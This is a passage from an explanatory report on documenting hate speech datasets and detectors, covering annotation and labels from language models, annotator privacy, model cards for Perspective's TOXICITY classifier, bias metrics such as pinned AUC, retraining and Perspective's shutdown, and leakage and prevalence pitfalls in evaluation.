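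*Web(er) of Hate* found that 48 of its 135 datasets used a majority vote, 27 brought in extra annotators, nine discarded disputed posts and eight held meetings to resolve disagreements. If an extra annotator made the final decision, the record should give that person's expertise and the number of labels they changed. If the annotators met, it should include their labels from before the meeting, because a senior or more confident colleague may have persuaded the others to change their labels.

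Majority votes also represent some annotators better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual labels with the majority label in three datasets. In one of them, a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, more than 450 annotators agreed very poorly with the majority label. Average agreement with the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. That gap is small, and judging sentiment is a different task from judging hate, but publishing only the majority label would hide a similar gap in any dataset.

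### Labels from language models

Some teams now have language models do part of the labelling. The prompt then replaces the labelling guidelines, so the record should include it in full. For ToxiREX, GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 training comments, while people labelled just under 3,000 test comments. GPT-4o had also chosen which conversations went into the dataset. Schouten and colleagues print the prompt for that step, in which they asked GPT-4o whether a comment was hate speech, although the dataset covers toxic language more broadly. Comments that are toxic but not hateful may therefore be rarer in the dataset than a user would expect, which users could not have noticed without the prompt.

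Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) kept people more closely involved in *When Hate Meets Facts*, where the task was to decide which claims in hateful and ordinary messages deserve fact-checking. One expert labelled every claim, and a language model labelled each claim three times. If the model's majority label differed from the expert's, or its three answers were all different, a second expert decided without knowing which label came from the model. The best of the 12 models they tried matched the first expert on about 59% of claims from hateful messages, so the second expert would have had to settle roughly two in five of those claims.

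Baumann and colleagues (2025), cited by Ocampo and colleagues, found that the choice of model and prompt can substantially change the labels. A record should therefore give the model's exact version, the date, the settings and the number of runs per text. Companies can change or withdraw commercial models, and Ocampo and colleagues avoided closed models because others might not be able to repeat the work.

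The record should also include the share of labels that people checked, how the team chose those labels and how often the checkers disagreed with the model. "Humans reviewed the labels" could mean 50 labels or 50,000. The team should also report whether the checkers saw the model's label before they decided, because people shown a suggested label may accept it too readily, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the label is right.

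### Individual labels and privacy

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which a team can release its labels. The team can publish only the merged label, the number or share of annotators who chose each label, each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, or individual labels with information about each annotator. They recommend releasing individual labels, and adding annotators' demographics where the team can do so responsibly.

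Individual labels let users choose their own rule for merging them. For a tool that alerts human moderators, two votes out of five might be enough to count the Norlander post as hateful, while automatic removal might require all five. Individual labels also let other researchers check the original analysis. Maurer and colleagues could correct for strict annotators only because Pei and Jurgens had released their ratings person by person. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures polarisation between groups of annotators, had few datasets to work with because many contain only merged labels or leave out demographics.

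The main argument against release is that someone might identify the annotators. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) considers this risk low for most medical datasets if the team randomises the identifiers, since the annotators are usually professionals who have given informed consent. Hate speech annotators, however, may be students, crowdworkers or members of the targeted group, and their answers can reveal their politics or their views on race to employers or online harassers.

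Demographic details can identify annotators even when their names are withheld. Among Pei and Jurgens' 262 annotators, the most common combination of gender, age band, race and education applied to 17 people, but many combinations applied to only one. The problem is worse in small pools. ToxiREX had three annotators for each language, and Schouten and colleagues report their demographics, expertise and personal experience of toxic language. This follows published recommendations and helps readers judge bias, but a fellow student could probably recognise someone from such a description.

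Teams can reduce the risk in several ways. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) mentions larger pools of annotators as one option, and notes that extra information about them is sometimes irrelevant. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that questions about people's online preferences were less intrusive than demographic questions and a very useful alternative for predicting ratings. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports percentages for the whole pool in a separate table for each attribute, so readers cannot combine one person's age, religion and language. Its tables also have an entry for people who withdrew their consent.

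For a small pool, the best compromise is probably to publish individual labels under random identifiers and give demographics only as totals. If all three annotators share an attribute, even the totals reveal too much, and the team should leave that attribute out. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer test whether the attribute affected the labels. As with the text of posts, a team could restrict the file linking labels to demographics to researchers who sign an agreement, provided the annotators consented to this before they started.

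## What should a detector's model card say, and what became of the first one?

A dataset record ends with the labels, so the trained detector is documented separately in a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, a one- or two-page document that reports results separately for different groups of people. Before then, developers often learned that a model failed for one group only when the people affected complained.

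Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for TOXICITY, the main classifier behind Perspective API. Users had already discovered that TOXICITY gave high scores to harmless comments about identity. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, this happened even though the Jigsaw team had found that the classifier did well on its test data and had then audited the human labels. One example in a set of Jigsaw slides is "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which received a toxicity score of 0.82.

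### The nine sections

The middle column of this table summarises the TOXICITY card. The last column lists what someone choosing a hate speech detector would need.

| Section | In the TOXICITY card | In a hate speech detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | A convolutional neural network (a model that picks out short patterns in text), which Jigsaw developed in 2017 | The exact version, changes since the last one, the definition of hate speech, the licence and a contact address |
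| Intended use | Helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments. Not for fully automated moderation or judgements about individuals | Suitable languages, platforms and text lengths, and what a user may do with the output |
| Factors | Terms for frequently attacked groups, with a focus on sexual orientation, gender identity and race | Target groups, dialects and kinds of hate, including any that the team could not test |
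| Metrics | Pinned AUC | Error rates at a stated threshold, and the reason for that threshold |
| Evaluation data | Artificial sentences made from templates | Real posts as well, with their source |
| Training data | Proprietary. Comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, with labels from crowdworkers | The dataset record, or at least the number of posts about each group |
| Quantitative analyses | Pinned AUC by identity term, for versions 1 and 5 | Results by group and combination of groups, with margins of error |
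| Ethical considerations | Jigsaw's five guiding values, and its decision to ignore users' history for the sake of privacy | Who each kind of error could harm, and what the team did about it |
| Caveats and recommendations | The test sentences cover only a small set of comments | Groups missing from the tests, and checks that users should run themselves |

For a platform, the exclusion of fully automated moderation is probably the most useful line in the TOXICITY card, since deleting every comment above some score would go against the developer's advice. Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to list uses that people might wrongly assume are fine, but the card does not warn against using TOXICITY to detect hate speech, as some researchers later did. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxic comments, which the card defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are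 likely to make someone leave a discussion.

In the factors section, developers should list everything likely to affect performance, say which of these they tested, and explain why they left out the rest. The TOXICITY card does not list religion, although *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) had reported a reason to expect errors. The word "muslim" appeared in 0.2% of the toxic comments in the Wikipedia training data but in only 0.1% of all comments. The card's factors also concern only the people a comment is about. Detectors can make more mistakes on some dialects than on others, so the list should include the writer's dialect even if the developers have no data to test it.

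The TOXICITY card gives no threshold because pinned AUC does not require one, but a platform needs a threshold to use the detector. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate and three other error rates from the confusion matrix, and explaining which of them the developers tried hardest to keep low. They suggest adding a slider to web page versions of the card to show the results at any threshold.

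Results for small groups need a margin of error too. If a detector flags 4 of 40 harmless posts about Norlanders, its false positive rate for that group is 10%, but with so few posts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups, since a detector could do well on posts about women and on posts about Norlanders but badly on posts about Norlander women. Most test sets will have even fewer posts about these combined groups.

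Mitchell and colleagues accept that training data may be secret, but they ask for at least a breakdown by group. The TOXICITY card does not have one. Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, show how useful it could have been. In the 127,820 Wikipedia comments used to train their toxicity classifier, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Anyone who saw those two percentages could have predicted the problem. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data reduced it with almost no loss of overall performance.

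The test sentences in the TOXICITY card come from the same work. Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", which produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every group gets the same sentences, so any difference in scores comes from the identity term. But the sentences are simple and blunt, and a detector that classifies them all correctly could still miss the Norlander post about locking up bikes. The card therefore also needs results on real posts, along with their prevalence and a check that none were in the training data.

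### How pinned AUC works, and what replaced it

Version 1 of TOXICITY did badly on template sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while version 5 gave more even results. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update a card with every release. They compared the versions using pinned AUC, a measure that Dixon and colleagues had introduced and that the same team soon criticised.

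Ordinary AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means the model ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calculating AUC within each group can miss bias. Dixon and colleagues imagined a model that gives higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not. Among those comments, the toxic ones still tend to score higher than the harmless ones, so AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". But harmless "short" comments outscore many toxic comments from the other groups, so AUC for all three groups together is only 0.79. This combined figure does not show which group is responsible.

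Pinned AUC compares one group at a time with the whole test set:

1. Take a sample of the comments that mention the group.
2. Add an equal number of comments at random from the whole test set.
3. Calculate AUC for the combined sample.

In the example, this gives 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other words.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that the result also depends on how many of the group's comments are toxic, which is a property of the test set, not the model. The example below shows why. It has 200 comments that mention Norlanders and 200 that do not, with 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments in each set. In each cell, half the comments get the first score and half get the second.

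| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention Norlanders | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 |

There are four ways to pair a harmless cell with a toxic one, and in three of them the toxic comment always scores higher. In the fourth, which pairs harmless Norlander comments with toxic non-Norlander ones, the harmless comment scores higher in a quarter of the pairs (0.7 against 0.6). All four pairings contain the same number of pairs, so pinned AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.94.

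If 150 of the Norlander comments are toxic and 50 are harmless, the comparison that contains the errors makes up a smaller share of the pairs, and pinned AUC rises to 0.97. If 50 are toxic and 150 are harmless, pinned AUC falls to 0.90, although the detector is equally biased in all three cases.

Borkan and colleagues produced the same effect with TOXICITY. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set, version 1's pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Real comments are rarely balanced. The team also released a dataset of 1.8 million of them, in which 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality.

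In a companion paper, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed reporting the comparisons that involve the group separately:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group. In the Norlander example it is 1.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value is a warning of false positives. In the example it is 0.75.
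- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value is a warning of missed abuse. In the example it is 1.

The share of toxic comments in the group does not distort any of these. Both papers tested versions 1 and 6 of TOXICITY on the template sentences, so their results can go side by side:

| Term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
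|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. Pinned AUC averaged this comparison with three others on which the model did well, so the result was 0.85. Version 6 was much better, but its pinned AUC of 0.96 for "gay" still obscured a weakness.

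Borkan and colleagues added two "average equality gaps", one for harmless comments and one for toxic comments, to measure shifts in scores that are too small to put comments in the wrong order. Each gap is the probability that a comment about the group scores higher than a background comment of the same kind, minus one half. A gap of 0 means no overall shift, and 0.5 means the group's comments always score higher. For harmless sentences with "queer", version 1 had a gap of 0.28 even though its BPSN AUC was 0.99. Such a gap might not matter to a platform with a high threshold, but it could affect one that sorts comments by score.

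Both versions did worse on real comments than on the templates. On short comments, version 6 did better than version 1 for most groups. The exceptions included comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which the developers had not added any harmless training examples. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. A card with only template results would have made the progress look larger than it was.

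The three AUC measures spread to hate speech research. *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset for explainable hate speech detection, uses them for ten communities. It also combines the communities' values in a generalised mean, which *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) traces to a public competition by Google's Conversation AI team. This mean raises each group's AUC to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With a negative p, the groups with the lowest AUCs affect the mean most. The mean is useful for ranking models, but a card should still list every group's values.

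### Retraining without notice

Updating the card with each release only helps if users know which release they are using. The TOXICITY card describes a convolutional network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its replacement, a single multilingual model of a different type that works on characters. Jigsaw published that change but did not announce every retraining. It posted some updates in an online group and warned that it could not notify users of all of them.

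Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this affected published results. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its published scores date from before September 2020. When they sent the same text to Perspective in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%.

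Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Ratings for some prompts with inventive swear words changed from harmless to toxic. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the model, but researchers were still comparing new scores with old ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored existing model outputs from HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, when it had been running for only about six months. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 of its 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is least toxic.

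Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. They measured expected maximum toxicity, which is the average, across prompts, of the highest score among a model's 25 completions of each prompt. UDDIA's figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and they found no announcement that explained the drop. Since newer scores tended to be lower, a team that compared new scores for its own method with a rival's figure from an older paper could report an improvement that came entirely from the scorer's retraining.

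Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors release the texts they scored, the scores and the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing results rescore everything together. Benchmark maintainers should keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too. Some researchers now keep better records. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, stored every raw response from Perspective.

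A version number with each score would have made changes much easier to spot. ORES, Wikimedia's service for scoring edits to Wikipedia, was returning one by 2016. In an example from Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES* (2016), the probability that one edit is damaging falls from 0.29 to 0.18 and the version in the response changes from 0.1.1 to 0.1.2, so anyone who had saved both responses could see why they differed.

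### The closure of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It will not help users move to another service. From January 2027, nobody will be able to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice to rescore old texts with Perspective.

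Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 used Perspective as a baseline model for detecting toxic or hateful text, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for such a central role, and several of their reasons are gaps in the documentation that a fuller model card could have filled. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic on either ground. The documentation did not mention that the classifier read only the first 501 characters of a text. Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean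 that 80% of such comments on a real platform would be toxic.

Other problems came from the way researchers used the scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that tested the scores as a measure of incivility in tweets from members of Congress, and no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. Developers also used Perspective both to filter language models' training data and to evaluate the finished models. If the filtering had removed harmless text about gay people, Perspective's scores for the finished models would not have revealed the mistake.

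Jigsaw was more open than most of its competitors. It published model cards, advice on thresholds and bias evaluations for Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tool's failures unusually easy to find. The amount of criticism is therefore weak evidence that Perspective was worse than other commercial tools.

Between May and August 2026, before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective. They published scores for 5.9 million texts, but not the texts themselves. Perspective gives users no version identifier, so they recorded the time of each request instead. The archive will let researchers compare new detectors with Perspective as it was in its last year. It can't recover the scores of earlier versions, so many older results will remain impossible to check.

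They also set ten requirements for a replacement that researchers themselves would control:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version, and a record of the model, dataset and metric behind each result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Input on who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
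| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source code, and no ties to a vendor or to the systems under evaluation |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation rules open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity written with affected communities, and a record of their disagreements |
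| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with the findings and fixes made public |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that none can end the service by leaving |

A thorough model card would do much to meet the validity and multilinguality requirements, and would help with reproducibility. It could not meet the requirements for independence and sustainability, because no document could have kept Perspective running. Hartmann and colleagues cite Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as evidence that a company can hand over a research tool instead of closing it. They have not built or costed a replacement for Perspective, and they name funding as one of the main obstacles.

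### When the detector is a language model with a policy

Some platforms will replace Perspective with a general language model. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend this to users of its Perspective plugin because it is more flexible and cheaper. The platform writes a policy and puts it in the prompt with each post, and the model classifies whether the post breaks the policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two moderation models with downloadable weights, also take a policy in the prompt. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and developers track versions of prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models.

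The nine sections still apply, but the card needs several additions.

The model card should include the full **policy text**, with a date and version number. The Norlander post fits some definitions of hate speech and not others, so results under one policy are weak evidence of performance under another, even for the same model.

**The prompt** includes everything else the model reads, such as instructions, sample posts and earlier messages in the conversation. As with labels from a language model, the developer should report the settings. The card should also say what the system does if the model refuses to answer or replies in the wrong format, because letting those posts through would produce different error rates from sending them to a moderator.

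**The exact model version** can be hard to identify. OpenAI offers its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name may change. A numbered name may also lead to a different model. According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, requests for Google's gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December 2026. A platform that needs stable results could download and keep a copy of a model's weights.

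Whether the card needs a **threshold** depends on how the system turns the model's answer into a decision. If the system uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" as a score, the card needs a threshold chosen with the same policy, prompt and model version. If it uses only the word itself, there is no threshold to report, but the card should give the share of posts that get the same answer when the developer runs them again.

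Changing any of these in effect creates a new detector. The control texts that Pozzobon and colleagues proposed for benchmarks would be useful here too. The platform could keep a few hundred labelled posts, run the detector on them after every change and add the results to the card.

Developers of conventional classifiers already handle some of the nine sections well in their cards, including intended use. *unbiased toxic roberta* is the card for a model from the Detoxify library, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers recommend the library for research, for further training on carefully built datasets and for helping moderators find harmful content faster. The developers of *toxic en*, a small English classifier, describe its purpose as "Triage, not verdict" and rule out removing posts without human review. Both statements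 are close to what Jigsaw wrote for TOXICITY.

The Detoxify card's caveats are another strength. It warns of bias against vulnerable minorities and limits the multilingual model to the seven languages in its training data. OpenAI's service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, which tells users roughly what it detects, but it does badly on model details because its name is changeable. One of the files for *toxic en* records the version.

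For quantitative analyses, *toxic en* has a separate macro-F1 score (an average of F1 over categories) for each file format, ranging from 0.804 to 0.820. Reporting these separately is good practice because a compressed copy of a model can make different decisions from the original. But these averages don't replace a breakdown by target group.

Training data matters most to people leaving Perspective. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions. A platform that switches to Detoxify can use one version for as long as it likes, but it will still be relying on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

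## Which details of an evaluation decide whether a reported score can be trusted?

A detector may reach a reported F1 of 0.93 because it recognises hate speech, because it was trained on many of the test posts, or because it learned patterns specific to the two people who wrote most of the hateful posts. The last two problems have affected results on one widely used dataset, and readers could not have detected either from the published descriptions.

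### When training and test posts overlap

Teams usually split a dataset at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. This works if the posts are independent, but social media posts often aren't. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a post and 85% of the data goes into training. If one copy is in the test set, the other has an 85% chance of being in the training set, and the detector can classify the test post correctly by memorizing its copy.

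Duplicates are common enough to matter. Rahman and colleagues removed about 8,000 duplicates from a dataset of 100,000 tweets. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, merged 36 English datasets to train a language model and removed 25,147 duplicates, or 3.7% of the examples, from this training data. Checking whether training posts also appear in a test set is a separate step from removing duplicates within the training data, and a paper should report both.

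Some teams duplicate posts on purpose. Because hateful posts are rare, they copy each one several times so that the detector does not learn to label every post "not hateful". This practice, called oversampling, is harmless if the team splits the data first and copies posts only within the training set. If the team copies posts before splitting the data, copies of the same post end up in both the training and test sets.

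In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete found this mistake in one of the two best published detectors for Waseem and Hovy's tweets, a 2018 system by Agrawal and Awekar. The other, a 2017 system by Badjatiya and colleagues, had a different flaw. It learned a numerical representation of each word from the labelled tweets, then trained a classifier on those representations. The first step used every tweet and its label, including those later used as the test set.

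Arango and colleagues reran both systems as published, then corrected the flaws and ran further tests. The table gives macro F1.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Flaw corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on a different dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two use three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the last two use only two (hateful and not hateful), but the direction is clear.

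The effect of oversampling is even worse than Arango and colleagues suggest. They imagine a team that makes three copies of every hateful tweet and then puts a random 15% of the rows in the test set. The chance that a given hateful tweet ends up in both sets is:

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

The first term covers tweets with one copy in the test set and two in training, and the second covers tweets with two in the test set and one in training. They conclude that a program that only looked for repeated tweets would catch 38% of the hateful test tweets. But that percentage is calculated over all hateful tweets, and most of them have no copy in the test set and should be left out. A hateful row in the test set has no copy in training only if both of its other copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. The program would therefore catch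 about 98% of the hateful test tweets without analysing their language.

The same author's tweets can also appear in both the training and test sets. Two people wrote 65% of the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues could still retrieve in late 2018. The team estimated that a program that only identified those two accounts would reach an F1 of 87%. When they kept each author's tweets in a single set, Agrawal and Awekar's system caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

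Unfamiliar authors may not explain all of that drop. Arango and colleagues averaged results over three splits, and in each one the author of nearly all the racist tweets was in the training set. The hateful test tweets were therefore almost all sexist, so the topics changed along with the authors. The dataset has too few authors to fully separate the two effects.

Outsiders can run this check only if they know which posts share an author. Davidson and colleagues supplied that information privately for their dataset. The organisers of SemEval 2019, a shared competition whose tweets form the "different dataset" in the table, refused to do so, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. Dataset creators could avoid this problem by publishing a ready-made split in which no author appears on both sides, which reveals very little about who wrote what.

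### Scores on other datasets

Badjatiya and colleagues' system, trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, detected 12.5% of the hateful tweets in the SemEval dataset, which has 9,000 tweets and covers hate against immigrants and women. Its F1 was 21.1 for the hateful class, 47.5 when the two classes were averaged with equal weight, and 51.6 when they were weighted by class size. A paper could report any of the three as "F1", and Badjatiya and colleagues did not specify in their original 2017 paper which average their 93% was.

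Arango and colleagues then built a new training set with at most 250 tweets per user in each class, and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The new set was half the size of the original, but F1 for hateful SemEval tweets rose to 52.8 for one system and 62.3 for the other. However, 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score 59. Macro F1, which penalises that strategy, rose only to 51.6 and 54.1. In an extended version of the paper, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021) added experiments across English and Spanish.

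Other teams had similar results. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed 12 studies that tested detectors on datasets other than their training data. Older neural networks lost around 30 points of macro F1 or more. BERT, a language model from 2018 that many later detectors build on, lost between 2 and 30 points across four datasets. The range is wide because some datasets resemble each other. Researchers traced the differences to search terms, topics, definitions and platforms, all of which belong in the dataset record. Yin and Zubiaga warn against ranking models on this evidence, since few of the studies used the same datasets.

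A team with only one dataset can still make the test harder by changing how it splits the data. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation (2023)* describes a method that groups posts by a model's internal representation of them and assigns the groups to training or test. One version caused "catastrophic drops" in performance compared with a random split. No visible property of the posts consistently explained the drops, so others can't recreate such a split from a description and need the team to publish the list of posts on each side.

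Newer language models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Edman and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on all 36 datasets and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of them. They also trained nine more versions, each without the training data from one of the test datasets.

| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompted, with no extra training | 50.4 |
| Trained on the other datasets only | 56.4 |
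| Trained on all datasets, including the test dataset's own training split | 70.3 |

Training on other teams' data raised the score by 6 points, and adding data from the team that made the test set raised it by another 14. A platform's posts come from none of the 36 datasets, so the middle row is the best estimate of the score the platform would get. The gap also varied too much between tasks for readers to subtract a standard amount from reported scores. On one task about offensive language, the score fell from 92.8 to 88.8 without the dataset's own training split. On a pair of tasks that included identifying whether hate was aimed at a particular target, it fell from 80.0 to 29.3, which was lower than the untrained model's score.

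The choice of outside data also matters. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues compared the target groups in academic datasets with the groups that people actually attacked on Twitter, for eight languages and four countries. Detectors did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. The comparison has only twelve data points, but it suggests testing on data that covers the groups people actually attack before looking for more data.

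### Language models that may have read the test

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a commercial language model was trained on. Many hate speech datasets are on public websites with their labels, so the model may have learned from the test posts before the test. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination (2025)* counts reworded copies as contamination too, and a search for exact matches would miss those.

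Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for indirect signs that GPT-3 models and several open ones had seen examples of the test tasks during training. After controlling for difficulty, they found that the models did surprisingly well on datasets released before the models' training data was collected, compared with datasets released afterwards. The datasets were not specific to hate speech and the models are now old, but anyone can still compare dates in the same way. A paper that tests a language model should give the dataset's release date and the model's training cutoff.

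The safest remedy for overlap between training and test data is to create new test data. *HateModerate (2023)* excluded anything in the training data of the detectors it compared and kept only newly created data in its test set. This protection is temporary, because later models may train on the published test set.

Leakage usually raises scores, so it casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify a representative sample of tweets, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. Leakage would not explain that weak result. If a newer model did better, readers would need to know whether it had been trained on the audit's published labels.

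The source of the test labels can also favour one detector. Becker and colleagues replicated HateBench, a comparison of detectors on machine-written text. They generated 16,524 new texts, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label them, and then dropped the refusals, which left about 11,000 texts. OpenAI's moderation model came first on every measure on these texts. On the original texts, which people had labelled, a detector called TweetHate had the highest F1. Becker and colleagues think the likely explanation is that OpenAI developed both the labelling model and the moderation model.

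Becker and colleagues mostly reproduced the published scores on the original texts. They had to rewrite the evaluation code because the original had not been released, yet their F1 was within 0.04 of the published figure for seven of the eight detectors. The exception was one version of Detoxify, which rose from 0.73 to 0.81, an increase they attribute to an updated model. However, they also chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each detector, apparently on the same texts they reported results for. Choosing a threshold on the test set gives the detector a small unfair advantage, which a team can avoid by choosing it on separate posts.

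The detectors scored much lower on a dataset of human posts than on machine-written texts. TweetHate's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.66, and Perspective's fell from 0.82 to 0.48. Someone choosing a detector for a forum would therefore learn little from the scores on machine-written texts.

### Precision at a different prevalence

Even a perfectly clean test overstates precision if hate is rarer on the platform than in the test set. A formula with the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the prevalence, p, shows by how much:

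precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The top line is the share of all posts that the detector flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags by mistake. For a detector with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.05, 10,000 posts would give these results:

| | 30% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 3,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (85% of these) | 2,550 | 85 |
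| Harmless posts | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged (5% of these) | 350 | 495 |
| Precision | 2,550 / 2,900 ≈ 0.88 | 85 / 580 ≈ 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

A paper should therefore give the true positive rate and the false positive rate at a stated threshold, along with the prevalence in its test set. Readers can then put their own platform's prevalence into the formula. If a paper gives only precision, recall and prevalence, they can still work out the missing rate:

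FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

A detector with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.85 has a false positive rate of about 0.05 if 30% of the test posts are hateful. Readers can't calculate this rate from precision and recall without knowing the prevalence. Accuracy is no substitute for these measures, since a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of posts are hateful.

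The formula also shows how large a test set needs to be. This detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flagged posts to be hateful at 1% prevalence. In a test set with 1,000 harmless posts, that rate equals nine mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.7%. Precision on the platform could then be roughly 34% to 64%. The true positive rate is similarly uncertain when a test set has few hateful posts. The Kenyan sample in *HateDay* has 20,000 tweets, but only 31 are hateful.

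The two rates don't transfer perfectly either, because they depend on what the posts are like. Tonneau and colleagues found between 2.5 and 19 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones, depending on the language, and detectors often confuse the two. In the 2026 audit, 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive. A false positive rate measured on polite conversation would underestimate the rate on a platform full of swearing, so the paper should describe the harmless test posts as well as the hateful ones.

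### Functional tests

An overall score also doesn't show which posts a detector gets wrong. Functional tests address this with groups of short examples, each group testing one ability. The best known is HateCheck, which Röttger and other researchers published in 2021.

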